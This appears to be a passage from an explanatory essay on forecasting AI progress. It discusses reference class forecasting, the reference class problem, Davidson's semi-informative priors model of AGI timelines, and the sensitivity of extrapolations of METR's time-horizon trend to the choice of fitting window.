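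The map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or, in many cases, whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread outside the mapped connections. In 2023, researchers at Princeton published measurements of how activity spread when they stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time, and the results differed from what the map alone would predict. Several groups have built simulated worms that move, but they had to estimate or adjust many of the values to make the movement realistic. A simulation adjusted this way can move realistically without reproducing how the worm's nervous system works, and it may fail when its surroundings change.

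Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were more careful in *Whole Brain Emulation*, their 2008 roadmap. They divided the task into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and running the model, and made their dates depend on how much biological detail an emulation would need. If the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough, they thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, with simple mammals one or two decades earlier. It is too early to score that forecast. Even a long delay might not prove it wrong, because the roadmap gives later dates if an emulation also needs detailed chemistry.

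Scanning has advanced a long way since then. In 2024 an international team published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, roughly 460 times as many as the worm. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly. But like the worm map, the fly map doesn't show how living neurons respond, because it was made by scanning dead tissue. Extending the trend in mapped neurons could therefore give a good forecast of the first mouse map but a poor one of the first mouse emulation.

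Metaculus users' forecasts for uploading *C. elegans* now seem much more cautious than Dalrymple's. In June 2026, 119 users gave a 20% chance that someone would do it before 2030.

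## Which past cases are a fair comparison for AI

Someone forecasting when a laboratory will upload a worm has to choose which past events to compare it with. They could use the mapping of nervous systems, which has sped up, or earlier promises to simulate brains, which failed. AI forecasters face the same choice, and it can affect the forecast more than any later calculation.

### The outside view

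In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team writing a school curriculum. The members' estimates of the time needed ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight years.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo discussed the case in a 1993 paper. The team had taken an inside view, which starts from the details of a plan. An outside view sets those details aside and starts from the outcomes of similar cases, called the reference class. It uses the spread of those outcomes as well as the average, as *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) explains.

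The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner identifies a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results, and finds where the new project belongs in that distribution. In 2004 guidance for the British government, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used cost overruns on past rail projects to calculate that a planner who wanted to be 80% sure of staying within budget should add 57% to the estimate. A rail line estimated at £100 million would need a budget of £157 million.

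The American Planning Association endorsed reference class forecasting in 2005, according to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). Flyvbjerg writes there that the method has proven more accurate than conventional forecasting, though he helped develop it. In the final step, planners may adjust the forecast if their project looks riskier or safer than the rest of the class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls these adjustments subjective because nobody can test them while the project is still a plan.

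In *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), Flyvbjerg, Massimo Garbuio and Lovallo describe two limits of the outside view that matter for AI. It can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and finding the right class of past cases "involves both art and science". Unlike a railway planner, who can look at dozens of finished railways, a forecaster of general intelligence in machines has no earlier case to use.

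### One event, many base rates

Any event belongs to many classes, and each may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn gave the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. Insurance tables for fifty-year-old Englishmen and for people with tuberculosis give him different chances of living another ten years. Alan Hájek, who later reviewed one of the AI forecasts discussed below, argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just those that define it as a frequency.

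Suppose a well-known person predicts that AI will match the best humans on a certain test by the end of next year. If we compare this with the *State of AI Report*'s one-year predictions, the base rate of success is 48%. If we compare it with the eleven notable predictions that jessicata graded for 2025, the rate is about 27%, because she judged eight of them wholly or mostly wrong. If we compare it with AI's record on similar tests, regardless of who made the prediction, the rate may be higher, because leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues.

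The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. When two classes give different probabilities, he thought the only remedy was to collect more data about cases that belong to both. That works for Venn's patient, because doctors can count fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis. In AI, often only a few cases belong to both of two plausible classes, or only the one being forecast does.

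### The candidates

**Earlier AI benchmarks** are the closest match for a new benchmark, because the same companies compete on them with similar methods and results arrive quickly. But people remember the benchmarks that laboratories tried hard to beat. Angry Birds, *Montezuma's Revenge* and adversarial robustness belong in the comparison too. A fair comparison would include every benchmark of a given type from the day of its release, even those that companies ignored.

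**Technologies with regular cost curves** provide much more data. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies. They fitted several formulas to the early part of each record and checked the forecasts against the later part. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, was the most accurate. A general form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as accurate.

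Farmer and François Lafond (2016) worked out how quickly such forecasts become unreliable. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have variance σ², and a forecaster estimates the average from m past yearly changes, the expected squared error of a forecast h years ahead is

σ²(h + h²/m).

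The forecast error comes from future shocks and from an imperfect estimate of the trend. When the trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, the typical error is 1.1σ at one year and 5.5σ at ten, where σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Real errors were larger because shocks in neighbouring years were correlated.

The price of computing clearly belongs in this class. Benchmark scores fit less well, because they can't go above 100% and no law connects a technology's cost with what it can do. The records also come mostly from technologies that were successful enough for people to keep measuring them.

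**Ambitious research goals** are a natural comparison for AGI because researchers have pursued it since the 1950s. This class includes goals that nobody has reached, such as a working simulation of a human brain, but lists of famous scientific achievements leave them out. The class is too broad to help forecast a benchmark score for next year.

**General-purpose technologies** such as electricity changed many industries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will spread in a similar way. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, the decades factories took to benefit from electric motors are a better guide to AI's economic effects than benchmark scores.

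One argument against this comparison is that software needs no new wiring. Another is that AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, but revenue can grow quickly from a small base long before national productivity changes, so this doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. A more serious problem is that there have been too few general-purpose technologies to give a reliable base rate. Their history also doesn't help much in predicting when AI will pass a particular test.

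**Sudden jumps** in past technologies show that trends can break. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and reported in 2020 that ten events had each produced more than a century's progress, at the earlier pace, on at least one measure. They included the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. However, the group was looking for jumps, so its count is not a fair estimate of how often they happen. The examples are a better reason to widen a forecast's range than to move its centre. For example, forecasters needed a long upper tail to allow for Minerva's jump on the MATH benchmark, even if they couldn't have known which month to expect it.

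**Past predictions about AI** are evidence about forecasters rather than technology, and forecasters have erred in both directions. Famous individuals have often expected too much, while panels and tournaments have underestimated benchmark scores. This comparison appeals to sceptics because so many confident predictions failed, but it is most useful when it is narrow. For instance, Musk's record on Neuralink is a good reason to expect his next date for the company to be too early as well.

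### Davidson's model of AGI

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) combined several of these classes in one calculation. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI and whether anyone had built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should have assigned in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

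A standard starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has failed to happen n times a chance of 1/(n + 2) of happening on the next try. If each year of research counts as a try, then after 64 years without AGI, the chance of AGI would be 1/66 in the next year and 20% over the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. The choice of a year is also arbitrary, and if each month counts as a try, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%.

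Davidson therefore chose the first-year chance, f, separately. After n failed years, the chance for the next year is

1 / (n + 1/f).

The chance of success within the next k years is then

k / (n + 1/f + k − 1).

With f = 1/300, n = 64 and k = 16, the probability is 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting f to 1/2 gives Laplace's 20% again. Davidson chose f by asking how likely success would be over several decades, so switching from years to months hardly changes his results.

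He used four reference classes to choose f. The last column below applies the formula to his figures.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 4.2% to 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Technology that transforms work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
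| Technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or 4.2% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and tried to allow for the failures missing from the list. The mathematical conjectures had the best data but were the least similar to AGI. His calculation for transformative technologies assumed only two past cases. He used the technologies under development in 2020 as a check, since a method that gave each of them a high yearly chance of success would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.

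He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. The table below shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for different values of f and different dates for the start of serious effort.

| First-year chance | Start in 2000 | Start in 1956 | Start in 1650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% |
| 1/100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% |
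| 1/300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Starting the count in 2000 assumes that earlier failures are weak evidence, because computing power comparable to the brain's only became affordable then. The start date makes almost no difference to someone who already thought AGI would be very hard. If f is 1/1000, 64 years of failure are unsurprising and barely change the forecast. A low estimate therefore comes mainly from the initial choice of f rather than from AI's long history of failure.

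Changing the unit of effort has a larger effect. Davidson tried counting 1% increases in the total years of work by AI researchers instead of calendar years. Research fields in general had grown about 4.3% a year, and he estimated that AI had grown about 11%, so each calendar year of AI research counts as roughly 2.5 ordinary ones. The 64 past years become about 159 and the 16 future years become about 40, which raises the chance from 4.2% to 8%.

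He also counted increases in the computing power behind the largest AI system. To compare computing power with research, he used an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a certain level of image recognition 44-fold in seven years, so he treated one doubling of research effort as equal to about five doublings of computing power. This gave a 7% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if the most expensive training run by then cost $100 million, and 13% if it cost $100 billion. After adding comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, he settled on 15% for the estimate based on computing power.

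Davidson had called the smaller sum conservative, and it was out of date by 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. The example shows that a forecast from reference classes can still depend on an ordinary forecast of spending.

He combined all three units, put some weight on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. Estimates differ because people judge the model's inputs differently, since everyone using it sees the same record of failure.

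The model leaves out evidence of how close AI is to AGI. If AGI hasn't arrived, the person in isolation becomes less confident each year, even in a year when AI wins an Olympiad gold medal. Davidson calculated that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. He meant the result as a starting point to combine with other evidence.

A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 guide to the model, went further and called the model useless, arguing that research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson's report offers a partial answer, which is to drop the idea of trials and read the formula as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need. He also tested versions in which AGI requires many separate achievements. These gave much lower chances of AGI in the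 1950s and 1960s, but after 50 years they agreed with the original within a factor of about two. Both answers support the formula's shape, but neither provides a well-founded value of f.

### Extending METR's trend

Trend extrapolation uses the evidence that Davidson left out. METR's measurements of AI time horizons show that forecasters who use it still face the problem of choosing comparisons, even though their reference class is the earlier part of the same series.

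In 2025 METR estimated that the 50% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes half the time, had been doubling every 207 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, enough time for 1.67 doublings, so the trend implied a horizon of 60 × 2^1.67 minutes, or 3.2 hours. METR put it at about 12 hours. Other doubling times would have given different forecasts from the same starting point:

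| Period used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Implied horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards, as METR estimated in 2025 | 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 2023 onwards, as METR estimated in January 2026 | 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 2024 onwards, as METR estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 14.8 hours |

The shorter windows look better partly because they include results from the months being forecast, so nobody could have used those fits in February 2025. But METR said in its 2025 paper that progress might have sped up in 2024. A forecaster who therefore assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted 7.4 hours, which is still too low but much closer.

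METR also introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, and in March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The 207-day trend and the 12-hour result therefore come from different versions of the test. The new tasks probably aren't the main reason the forecast was too low, because the doubling time for the full series since 2019 was 196 days on the new set, close to the old figure. The 12-hour result is uncertain because few of the tasks take people that long, but even 6 hours would be nearly twice the forecast.

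Choosing where to start the trend means deciding which past years resemble the coming one. A forecaster who uses the long window assumes that 2026 will be like 2019 to 2025, while one who uses the short window assumes that something changed in 2024, perhaps because companies began training models to reason at length, and that the change will last. The short window also has fewer past changes to average, so under Farmer and Lafond's formula, the error in the trend grows faster as the forecast extends further ahead.

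The windows soon give very different forecasts. A 12-hour horizon that doubled every 207 days would reach about 140 hours in two years, or three and a half working weeks. If it doubled every 89 days, it would reach about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years.

### Reference class tennis

Two people can each pick a reference class, or set of past cases, that supports the view they already held. One might compare AGI with failed predictions and the other with saturated benchmarks, and neither has a reason to accept the other's choice. Critics of the outside view call this "reference class tennis".

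Yudkowsky, who put higher odds than Christiano on the Olympiad gold, has long argued that the outside view works when a new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from one another. Someone estimating how long Christmas shopping will take, for example, can look back on a dozen similar Christmases. If the new case is less like the past ones than they are like each other, he calls the comparison an analogy. He thinks that choosing one of a hundred possible reference classes for an event twenty years away assumes the conclusion.

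Kokotajlo, before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view" because it had come to cover too many methods. These included extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, distrusting ideas that sound strange, and plain intuition about what is likely. People had even described the same model of AI progress as both an inside view and an outside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Research on reference classes had given the term prestige, so applying it to weaker methods made them sound better supported than they were. He wanted people to name the method they were using, such as an analogy or a trend.

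Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes themselves, but some readers objected to his proposal to avoid the term "outside view". One said that speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would fix most of the confusion. The same reader noted that participants in Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments always had many classes to choose from, and the good forecasters still predicted well. Another critic thought that avoiding a word for a while can help people examine an idea, but that a permanent ban had made conversations worse. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban would work, because people would call their analogies "reference class forecasting" instead.

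The point about Tetlock's tournaments is weaker for AGI, which lacks the precedents and quick answers that most tournament questions had. The reader who made it also gave a more persuasive example of a reference class that helps with AI. Some people had argued that AI reached the intelligence of an insect just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive when computers match the human brain. But researchers had already made similar claims about insect-level AI in 1990 and 1998. Clever people had therefore found the comparison convincing before, without human-level AI following soon after. That doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to give it less weight.

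Kokotajlo's advice is worth following even if people keep the term "outside view". A forecaster who says "on the outside view, this is unlikely" gives others nothing to check. If she says that 48% of the predictions on a particular list came true, they can ask who made the list and whether the new prediction belongs on it.

### Rules for choosing

The most useful rule is to choose past cases that match the kind of milestone being forecast. Past scores on a benchmark are the first comparison for next year's score, and similar benchmarks help check how much the trend might change. For approval of a brain implant, earlier devices are a better guide than the pace of software progress, because most of them took a long time to win approval. For effects on jobs or productivity, the spread of electricity and computers is more relevant than benchmark scores or device approvals. A forecast that AI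 will transform medicine within five years involves several of these kinds of milestone, and the slowest may determine when the change happens.

Using several reference classes protects against one bad choice. In Davidson's model, giving equal weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 produces an average 9.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But 64 years without AGI would be much less likely if the first figure were right than if the last were, so the weights should change. They become about 7%, 36% and 56%, which lowers the average to 5.4%.

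Averaging across reference classes helps little if the classes share a bias. Lists of famous inventions and lists of technologies with long cost records both over-represent successes, so agreement between them is weak evidence. If classes still disagree widely after such biases are corrected, the forecaster should give a wide range instead of a confident average.

Forecasters should also choose the reference class before they calculate a forecast from it. In Britain, official guidance sets the uplift for each type of transport project, so someone promoting a railway can't look for a class with smaller overruns. AI forecasters have no such guidance, but they can write down the measure, the starting year and the rule for excluding cases in advance. For METR's trend, this would stop them from fitting it to three different periods and reporting the one that gives the date they expected.

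Finally, forecasters should test any method for choosing reference classes on questions that have already resolved. Nagy and colleagues did this by hiding the later part of each cost record. Davidson suggested applying his model to technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important, to see whether its probabilities matched what happened, but left this for future research. In AI, an analyst could go back to the start of each year, apply every candidate class using only the data available then, and score the results. The test should probably include simple rules such as trend extrapolation, which individual participants in the 2022 tournament didn't beat.

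Such a test would still need to cover more than one period. A short window would probably have done best on time horizons from 2024 to early 2026, because progress was speeding up, but it would overshoot badly in the first year that progress slowed.
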